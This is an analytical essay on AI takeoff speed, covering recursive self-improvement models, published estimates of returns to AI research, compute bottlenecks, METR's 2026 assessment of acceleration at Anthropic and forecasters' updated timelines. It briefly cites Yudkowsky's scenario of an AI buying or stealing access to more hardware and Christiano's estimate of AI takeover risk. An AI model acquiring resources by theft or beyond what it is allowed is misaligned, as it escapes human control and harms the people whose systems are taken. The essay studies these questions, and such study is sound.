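At a factor of 0.5, AI therefore eventually doubles the effect of people's work. At 0.9 it multiplies the effect by 10, and at 0.999 by 1,000. Progress would still die out at any of these factors if people stopped working, so large effects on research should appear before improvement can sustain itself.

Above 1, the total grows without limit, though slowly at first. The table shows how much improvement one unit has led to after a given number of rounds.

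| Rounds | Total at 0.999 | Total at 1.001 | Time at a week per round | Time at an hour per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 105 | 23 months | 4 days |
| 1,000 | 632 | 1,717 | 19 years | 6 weeks |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 22 million | 192 years | 14 months |

After 100 rounds, an observer could barely tell the two processes apart. The difference becomes huge only after thousands of rounds. At 1.001, the improvement made in each round takes nearly 700 rounds to double, which is 29 days even if a round lasts only an hour. Doubling is much faster further past the threshold, taking about seven rounds at 1.1 and one round at 2.

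### Delayed neutrons

The first nuclear reactor, which Yudkowsky described in 2013, shows how much the length of a round matters. Enrico Fermi's team had stacked uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago, and on 2 December 1942 they pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod a little at a time. After each pull the neutron level rose and then settled, as the formula for factors below 1 predicts. After the last pull the factor was 1.0006, and the level doubled every two minutes, rising about 16,000-fold in the 28 minutes before the team shut the reactor down.

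The reaction grew that slowly because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the further decay of fission products. Without these delayed neutrons the multiplication factor was only 0.9946, so the reaction could not grow until they arrived. If the prompt neutrons, which come straight from fission, had reached the same factor of 1.0006 by themselves, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the whole 28-minute rise would have taken about a second and a half.

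AI research also has fast and slow loops. In the examples from *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, improving the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) takes seconds, improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades. According to the paper, the fastest loops will probably run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes, because each covers only a tiny part of what makes an AI good at research. If so, they resemble prompt neutrons at 0.9946, and the slower loops determine how fast AI improves.

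Yudkowsky called an AI "prompt critical" if it can reinvest its improvements quickly, without waiting for new chip factories. Such an AI might still have to wait weeks for a training run, so prompt criticality does not guarantee that the gap will last only days.

*Why AI may not foom*, an older forum post, objects that the reactor model offers little insight into timing, because the short generation time of neutrons is no reason to expect a short one in AI. A footnote to Yudkowsky's 2013 account says that he intended no argument by analogy, so he had less to defend here than the post suggests. The reactor illustrates a threshold well, but it is a poor basis for estimating that the gap would last a month or an hour.

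### Whether 1 is a special point

People who expect a gradual takeoff also doubt that the threshold matters much. They think the factor may pass 1 long before takeoff, while AI still improves itself more slowly than people improve it. In the simplest model of this view, people improve AI at a constant rate and AI adds an amount proportional to its own quality, so progress shifts smoothly from linear to exponential. The important date in this model is when AI starts to contribute more than people do, and nothing dramatic happens when self-improvement can first sustain itself.

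*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) supports part of this reply with a more detailed model. It defines a reproduction number for AI research, which is the productivity that a better AI adds to research divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. The growth rate passes smoothly through zero at this threshold, so progress may look like ordinary acceleration just after a system crosses it.

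The development cycle also limits how fast the feedback can amplify an improvement. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, an improvement cannot double in less than six months, however much research the AI does.

Burtsev ran the model several times, changing only the strength of feedback. He placed AI with broad human-level competence halfway between today's AI and the limit of the current approach, and superintelligence four-fifths of the way to that limit. In the model without feedback, human-level AI arrives in 2050. The middle column below follows from his formula.

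| Strength of feedback | Reproduction number at human level | Time from human level to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 72 years |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 53 years |
| 3 | 0.74 | 12 years |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.7 years |
| 15 | 3.7 | 5 months |

Feedback cuts the interval from 72 years to 12, even though the reproduction number stays below 1 the whole time and nothing changes abruptly at the threshold. Nobody has measured the strength of the feedback, and Burtsev picked values that would produce different behaviour, so he does not offer these intervals as forecasts. They are most useful as a warning about models of this kind, because changing one unmeasured number shortens the interval from a human lifetime to less than half a year.

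He also found that several laboratories can each be below 1 while the group as a whole is above 1, because they pass improvements to one another. A company that measured only its own feedback could therefore fail to notice when the group crosses that threshold. In his example, the interval was 2.8 years with open exchange between laboratories and 6.1 years for closed ones, even though he assumed that the open group put in less effort.

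### The growth equation

Most models of takeoff use continuous growth in place of separate rounds. Let *S* be the software level, meaning how much research AI can do on a fixed set of chips. In the standard equation,

growth rate of *S* ∝ *S*^*e*, where *e* = λ − β.

λ (lambda) is the gain from extra AI labour. Doubling the labour makes research 2^λ times as fast, and λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. β (beta) is the loss from ideas getting harder to find. Each doubling of *S* uses up some of the easier ideas and makes research 2^β times as slow.

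So when the software level doubles, the same chips do twice as much research, and the next doubling takes 2^(−*e*) times as long as the last. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, *e* is 0.2 and each doubling takes 87 per cent as long as the one before. When *e* is positive, the doubling times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum:

time for all doublings = first doubling ÷ (1 − 2^(−*e*)).

The table starts from a doubling that takes three months, and counts that doubling in the totals.

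| *e* | Each doubling, compared with the last | First seven doublings (128-fold) | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 15% longer | 33 months | no limit |
| 0 | the same | 21 months | no limit |
| 0.2 | 13% shorter | 14 months | 23 months |
| 0.5 | 29% shorter | 9 months | 10 months |
| 1 | half as long | 6 months | 6 months |

The last row follows the same pattern of halving intervals as Christiano's schedule. The idea predates both sides of this debate. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, imagined AI taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the next would take one year and the next six months, and all of them would be over within four years. In the standard equation, *e* can't quite reach 1, because that would require that AI researchers never duplicate work and that ideas never get harder to find. A schedule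 that starts with a three-month interval therefore can't total less than six months.

The totals are proportional to the length of the first doubling. One common estimate is that algorithmic efficiency, the amount of AI a given amount of computing power yields, triples every year, which means it doubles every 7.6 months. If the first doubling takes that long, the 23 months become nearly five years and the 6 months become 15 months.

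A useful measure of the gap is the time until research runs at *m* times its starting speed, which is the total time multiplied by (1 − 1/*m*). A tenfold acceleration takes 21 months if *e* is 0.2 and a little over five months if *e* is 1. To reach that speed on the same chips, software has to become 10 times as good if *e* is 1, but 100,000 times as good if *e* is 0.2. There may not be that much improvement left to find, so a weak feedback loop could accelerate research for a year or two and then run out of improvements before it produced a great self-improver.

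This simple form of the equation also leaves out human researchers, so it applies only once AI does nearly all the work. If the gap starts when AI doubles the speed of research, the estimate must also include the time from that doubling to full automation.

Infinitely many doublings can't happen in six months, because the research cycle almost certainly can't shrink to nothing. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests a plausible sequence in which progress first speeds up as AI shortens the research cycle, then continues at a fast but steady exponential rate once the cycle can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. A great self-improver doesn't need infinite growth, since even a steady tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year.

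### What goes into the published models

Davidson's 2023 model was an early attempt to calculate a takeoff in detail. It forecast that AI would take three years to go from being able to do a fifth of human jobs to being able to do all of them. Its main input was a guess that the second level would need about 10,000 times as much effective computing power as the first, counting better algorithms as well as more chips. Effective computing power would therefore have to double every 2.7 months on average, helped by growing investment and AI's own research.

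Many later models hold the number of chips fixed and ask whether software alone can keep accelerating. They usually describe the feedback by the returns to research, *r* = λ/β, which is how many times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Acceleration requires *r* above 1. It follows that

*e* = λ × (1 − 1/*r*),

so an estimate of *r* can be turned into a length of time. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects the published estimates. The last two columns below add *e* and the total time, for a three-month first doubling and the most favourable λ of 1.

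| Evidence | Returns *r* | Range | *e* | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | −0.20 | no limit |
| Recent AI models, Tadepalli's estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.07 | 5.6 years |
| Computer vision, Forethought's estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.17 | 27 months |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.21 | 23 months |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.47 | 11 months |

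Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. A second Forethought report gives a range of 1 to 4 without a central figure, and a value of 4 would reduce the total to about seven months. None of the central estimates gives a total close to a month, and if λ is 0.5 instead of 1, *e* halves and every finite total roughly doubles.

Forethought's 2025 forecast gave about a 60 per cent chance that a software-driven explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit more than ten years into the same period. These figures estimate how much progress happens in a year, so they can't be converted directly into the time between two particular systems.

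Tadepalli objects that this approach treats many weak researchers as a substitute for one strong one. By that logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. A sustained acceleration requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

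Tadepalli measured capability by the length of task that AI can complete, which has recently doubled about every four months. He estimated that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the research work that people still do. This gave capability returns of 3.45, far above the required 1, while efficiency returns were only 1.07. In 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs, both conditions held 49 per cent of the time. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges come from sparse historical data. His more reliable result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced a sustained acceleration, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did.

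Passing the test narrowly doesn't make takeoff fast. At returns of 1.07 the process accelerates, but the table gives it more than five years.

### A factor of about 0.6

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the feedback from algorithmic efficiency to AI ability, from ability to research effort, and from effort back to efficiency. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so doubling efficiency again requires doubling effort again. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, which is about 15 per cent more research per point.

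They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent, by spreading a fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

A return of 9 per cent, when the loop needs 15 to sustain itself, corresponds to a multiplication factor of about 0.6. By the formula from the start of this section, feedback of that strength would eventually make algorithmic progress more than twice as fast as it would be with growth in people and chips alone. If the engineers' true gain was twofold, the factor is about 0.3 and progress would be about 1.4 times as fast. Both cases fit the gradualist view that AI noticeably speeds up research before it can sustain progress by itself.

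The conclusion that AI is below the threshold is fragile, though. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been improving tenfold each year instead of threefold. With that figure, their formula's requirement falls from 15 per cent to about 7, which is below the estimated 9 per cent. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the requirement. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

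In a note from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the economists called the numerical estimate very loose and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the return per point to rise, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A factor of 0.6 measured over the past year and a half may therefore be too low for the newest models.

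### Whether computing power holds research back

All of these estimates overstate the speed of progress if AI researchers run short of chips for experiments. AI companies value experiments highly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on the final training runs of its products.

Extra labour may still help without extra chips, even when spending is high. How much it helps depends on how easily labour can replace chips in research, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At 0, each researcher needs a fixed number of chips, so adding only researchers achieves nothing. At 1 or above, enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. The next table shows the maximum research speed-up from unlimited AI labour if the number of chips stays fixed and the two inputs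 start out equally important.

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum research speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2x |
| 0.8 | 16x |
| 0.9 | 512x |
| 1 or more | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers is 0.5, a great self-improver is impossible without more chips, but at 0.9 the shortage of chips would hardly matter until research was already hundreds of times as fast. The main attempt to measure this elasticity, by the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, used changes in the relative prices of chips and researchers. Their estimates ranged from no substitution to easy substitution, depending on the method, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. It is also unclear whether experiments have to get larger as the best models do. If small experiments remain informative, better algorithms reduce the computing power each one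 needs, which partly relieves the shortage.

Training may create a separate bottleneck. Gundlach and colleagues found that better pretraining algorithms cut the computing power needed by a factor of 2.5 each year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. Many improvements therefore seem to help only when developers also use more computing power. In the extreme case, AI could discover excellent algorithms that bring no benefit until someone builds a larger data centre. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were working on large models. If chips had stopped improving, they might have looked for different algorithms, and automated researchers still could.

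Over a long gap, companies can also buy more chips. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, a rate that multiplies it by about eleven in two years but adds only about 10 per cent in a month. A compute bottleneck therefore does much more to rule out a very short gap than to lengthen one that already lasts years.

Burtsev's model suggests how much spare computing capacity a short transition might need. For illustration, he assumed that superintelligence takes 100 times as much computing power as human-level AI and that capacity grows by about a quarter each year. His five-month transition would then require nearly 90 times more capacity than the human-level system needed, already available when that system arrived.

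### Running out of easy improvements

AI may also speed up only the parts of research that are easiest to automate. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low ones. It clears those quickly and then contributes much less until somebody builds a taller robot. A company could see rapid progress for a few months and mistake it for the start of a takeoff.

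Cunningham and colleagues call these episodes growth spurts. If the code that runs calculations on a chip is already 50 per cent efficient, perfecting it can only double its speed. If training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI reduces one of them to almost nothing, the total falls by almost half, and further improvements to that process save little more. In a similar example from *Why AI may not foom*, a programmer who spends 5 per cent of the day looking through code becomes only about 5 per cent faster when a perfect tool does it instantly.

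These limits are harder to apply to AI that keeps getting better at new kinds of task, because it may learn to make harder improvements before the easy ones run out. Tadepalli estimates that capability is improving much faster than this requires, which suggests that it has been happening. But the estimate comes from tests of software and research tasks with clear results, and AI may progress more slowly at choosing which questions to study. If so, AI would master the easy part of research very quickly but remain a mediocre self-improver for a long time, becoming a great one only after it had learned the rest.

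### Assumptions that give a gap of days

The growth equation allows a takeoff of any length, depending on how long the first doubling takes. For all the doublings to fit into a month, the first can take no more than 15 days if *e* is 1, or four days if *e* is 0.2. Human researchers take 7.6 months per doubling, so the first system to do nearly all AI research must already work about 15 to 60 times as fast as they do. For all the doublings to fit into five days, it must work about 90 to 360 times as fast.

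A system like that is great from the start. The equation gives a gap of a month or less only if AI's contribution has already jumped, or if the gap is measured from a late starting point, as with the shortest gaps on Christiano's halving schedule.

A real jump to such speeds would require the AI to get most of its improvement from changes that take hours, such as better scaffolds or small adjustments to an existing model, rather than from new pretraining runs. It would also need plenty of idle or easily obtained computing power, and research in which thinking could largely replace experiments. In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario for a prompt-critical AI, the system avoids most of the slow steps by rewriting its own software or by buying or stealing access to far more hardware.

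No one has published an estimate of how strong the feedback is when it runs only through such fast changes. Existing estimates combine these changes with new training runs and whole generations of models. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report how long their research cycles take, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it. A laboratory could go further by keeping its chips and pretrained model the same, letting AI improve everything else, and measuring whether each round of gains is larger than the last. A gap of days would become much more plausible if the gains kept growing over many rounds, but if they faded after a few, the length of a training run would better indicate how fast takeoff could go.

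## Checking the estimates against AI that now speeds up AI research

When Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this in 2021, AI barely helped with AI research, so they had to reason from chimpanzees, Go programs and chain reactions. Five years later, AI does a growing share of the work at the leading laboratories, and outsiders have tried to measure how much this speeds up progress. If today's AI counts as a mediocre self-improver, part of the gap has already passed, and any estimate shorter than the time elapsed so far is wrong.

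### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

The most detailed outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

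METR measured Anthropic's progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise it.

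When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The lower figure matters because Christiano's marker for the start of the gap was a doubling in the speed of the whole field, and one company can double its pace without the field doing so.

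A faster trend is also different from a single jump. A larger model can produce a jump by itself, while feedback should keep the trend steeper afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the scores of unreleased models rule out the view that Anthropic made one large step with its Mythos model in spring 2026 and otherwise kept its old pace, but accepts that this was a valid reading of the public data on released models. The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) finds that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits METR's graph quite well, which would leave less of the acceleration for feedback to explain.

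METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts METR's estimates into a research speed-up of 1.7x due to AI. Crediting AI with 80 per cent of a doubling gives about the same result, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. If the all-developer figure of 1.4 is right, the same calculation gives 1.3x.

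Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but could not describe estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR took no payment for the work. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

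It isn't obvious whether Anthropic would prefer to report a high or a low figure for how much AI speeds up its research. It may want a high one because it has filed to sell shares, or a low one because it has promised precautions at a certain speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

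### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates the researchers' speedup in three steps.

She begins by separating algorithms from training compute. A model's ability depends on how much computing power its developer uses and on how much the algorithms achieve with each unit. If computing power kept growing at its old rate, algorithms have to account for the whole acceleration. Suppose algorithms used to supply a share *s* of all progress. For progress as a whole to go *m* times as fast, algorithmic progress must go

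1 + (*m* − 1)/*s*

times as fast. When *m* is 2, this gives 3 if algorithms supplied half of earlier progress and 2.5 if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra suggests the same range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Her second step accounts for experiments, which need computing power as well as labour. If the two matter equally in research and only labour increases, the speed of progress rises with the square root of labour. Making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour.

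Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Laboratories used to offset this by hiring, but the human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months of this, the labour uplift may now be about 10x, though she stresses that substantially more or less is plausible.

The result depends heavily on the starting speed-up. The table repeats her first two steps for other speed-ups, assuming that algorithms supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier progress. It leaves out the third step.

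| Research speed-up due to AI | Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Labour uplift required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 1.6–1.8x | 2.6–3.2x |
| 1.7x | 2.1–2.4x | 4–6x |
| 2x | 2.5–3x | 6–9x |
| 3x | 4–5x | 16–25x |

Cotra compares a 10x labour uplift to a bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day that passes outside. This differs from having ten times as many staff, who would get in one another's way.

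Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12x, which fits her estimate well, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, citing its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers from such surveys.

The amount of code gives a more conservative figure. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), also of METR, calculates that coding agents alone must have given researchers an uplift of more than 2x, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

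Opinions have also changed quickly. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a 4x uplift at that time very unlikely. A roughly 10x uplift by November would mean either that the essay was wrong or that the help researchers get from AI more than doubled in seven months.

Cotra concludes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That would require acceleration to compound, and a doubled pace doesn't show that it will. In the growth equation, progress could double in speed and then stay at that speed if ideas get harder to find as quickly as AI gets better at finding them.

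By the same arithmetic, for the research speed-up to compound from 2x to 4x without faster growth in computing power, the labour uplift would have to rise from 6–9x to 30–49x. On Christiano's illustrative schedule, the step from 2x to 4x takes six months.

### More chips for experiments

METR excluded faster growth in the computing power used to train models. But laboratories also use a great deal of computing power to test ideas, and Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that much of the speed came from this testing compute. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has good reason to give them more chips for testing them.

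He uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If AI makes labour *K* times as productive and the company also gives its researchers *K* times as many chips, software progress becomes *K* times as fast. Measured in doublings, labour accounts for 55 per cent of that gain and chips for 45 per cent. Dividing METR's 80 per cent in the same proportions attributes 44 per cent to AI and 36 per cent to chips.

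One could still credit AI with the full 80 per cent, since the extra chips would have been much less useful without AI to think up experiments and write the code for them. The disagreement about the past year is therefore partly about how to assign credit. It matters more in practice for the next year, because a company can run more copies of an AI model much sooner than it can build a data centre. In this equation, a tenfold rise in labour makes software progress ten times as fast if chips also increase tenfold, but only 3.5 times as fast if chips stay fixed.

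Tadepalli's argument also weakens the case for a labour uplift of 10x. By his equation, if only labour had increased, an uplift of about 5x to 7x would have been needed to make algorithmic progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If chips had increased by the same factor as labour, an uplift of 2.5x to 3x would have been enough, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether chips increased in step. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This makes Tadepalli's account plausible, but total spending includes training and serving customers as well as experiments. Spending was also growing fast before October 2025, and chips can explain an acceleration only if the supply for experiments began to grow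 faster. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing its monthly research compute.

The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that the feedback is strong enough to run away. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the self-improvement loop would need to be five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself. In the terms used for the chain reaction, his estimate implies a multiplication factor of 0.1 to 0.2, which would eventually make progress 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast as without feedback.

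Naam published his estimate in September, six weeks before METR's assessment, and argued in part that there was no sign of acceleration. That argument now looks weak, at least for Anthropic. A speed-up of 1.7x implies a factor of at least 0.4, two to four times his estimate. But the bottom of METR's range, 1.3x, falls to about 1.2x when 80 per cent of the speed-up is attributed to AI, and that is compatible with Naam's upper figure.

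METR's assessment doesn't refute Naam's other objections. He argues that real AI research is harder than benchmarks, that each further step takes exponentially more resources, and that laboratories may need better AI just to maintain the present rate of progress. A factor of 0.4 is still well below 1, so a 1.7x speed-up could be close to the most that today's feedback will ever produce. It could equally be the early part of a process whose factor has already passed 1, because the two cases look much the same at first. Naam says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that better data is needed.

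### What AI does inside the laboratories

Companies have begun to publish their own measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how they divide their computing power. Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that Claude led more than 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

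OpenAI's figures measure how much its researchers use AI. According to Patel, the heaviest tenth of users among them went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 worth by the end of August. This shows that researchers find the agents useful enough to run on a large scale, but not that they get seven times as much value from them, since people usually start with the most valuable uses.

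Scores on tests of particular skills have risen even faster. Tom's Hardware describes a test in which Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026, so the speedup doubled about every eleven or twelve weeks. On Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May. Neither result translates directly into faster research. Engineers have already spent years optimising the code that trains real models, so the remaining gains are probably far smaller than 52-fold.

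A superhuman AI researcher needs research taste as well as coding skill, and coding was always likely to be the easier part. Better taste would ease the compute bottleneck, because a researcher who learns as much from one experiment as others learn from two effectively has twice as many chips. In Greenblatt's equation, that would make software progress about 1.4 times as fast. But choosing the next experiment on a set problem is a narrower skill than deciding which problems a laboratory should work on for the next year, and it is much easier to test.

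Drawing on METR's interviews, Bot Mutiny reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, but that researchers described "signs of life" and thought such contributions could come soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. The interviews covered one company, and much of the basis for the bottleneck finding is redacted.

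On this evidence, today's AI fits the label "mediocre self-improver" fairly well. It adds noticeably to progress and already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work, but people still have to direct the most important parts.

### How forecasters responded

The acceleration surprised even people who expected a fast takeoff. Lifland and colleagues had updated their forecasts less than three months earlier, and the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 per cent chance that progress would reach at least 1.7 times its old speed by November 2026. AI's effect on the pace of research is now about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which many readers had considered extreme. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

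In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the AI Futures Project with the shortest timelines, estimated a 50 per cent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. In November, all the project's forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. The table shows the methods behind the change.

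| Method | Superhuman AI researcher | Months from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 | 3 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 | 8–10 |
| Growth in the uplift from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | 8–13 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's work that AI can do | Late 2027 | about 12 |
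| Exponential growth in the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 | about 19 |

The first method gives the earliest date partly because it includes the effect of further automation. Its model gives a later date if it must also match a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026, because the speed-up then rises more slowly from May to November than in most of the model's runs.

All the dates fall within a year and a half of one another, but this agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the methods share much of their evidence, nearly all of it from Anthropic. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, several of the dates will be wrong. The methods also forecast when AI can replace human researchers, which is the earliest reasonable end of the gap, so a great self-improver may take longer.

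Christiano told Patel in November that there was a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, assuming developers don't slow down. He put the risk that AI takes over or disempowers humanity in that time closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. He now heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, but he was speaking for himself.

This needn't be a move towards Yudkowsky's view, though it may sound like one. Christiano argued that people would see AI speed up research for some time before a takeoff, but he never said the takeoff would be far away. If AI is already making progress 1.7 times as fast, a smooth acceleration could produce something like superintelligence within about a year.

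Patel changed his mind further. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030. He thinks AI may match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He was impressed by how quickly AI had gone from struggling with school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. AI solved it by persistently combining known ideas, without inventing new fields of mathematics. Patel thinks AI research rewards that kind of work even more than mathematics does, because laboratories care mainly about whether a method works.

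One reader objected that the hard part of AI research is deciding what to measure, since an AI can score well on a poorly chosen measure without becoming more useful. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that general improvements tend to show up on many measures. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to translate text, but it also turned out to be good at generating images.

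His reply is strongest for pretraining, where better prediction has long come with broader ability. It is weaker for skills such as managing a long project, where a lab may find out only months later that it rewarded the wrong thing. Patel accepts that today's models are still worse than people at nearly everything, but he expects automated research to fit as much progress as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6 into one year, which would be roughly six times the old pace.

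Other people who follow the same evidence have changed their estimates less. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Their disagreement about the next two years is much smaller than the one in 2008 between Hanson's estimate of decades and Yudkowsky's of hours.

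### How long the mediocre stage has lasted

How much of the gap has already passed depends on where it starts.

| Start of the gap | Reached | Time passed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes coding for research a little easier | 2021 | Over 5 years |
| Progress at Anthropic starts to speed up | October 2025 | 14 months |
| Labour uplift above 2x at Anthropic | By the end of June 2026 | Over 5 months |
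| Research speed-up of 1.2x due to AI | May 2026 | 7 months |
| Research speed-up of 1.7x due to AI | October or November 2026 | 1 to 2 months |
| Research speed-up of 2x due to AI | Not clearly reached | – |

The dates are approximate. METR thinks other factors helped start the acceleration in October 2025, so AI may have become important only some months later. Kwa calculated the labour uplift, and the 1.2x in May is an input to the AI Futures Project's model, not a measurement. But the dates and figures are consistent with one another and with Anthropic's report that Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research in February to a quarter of it in August.

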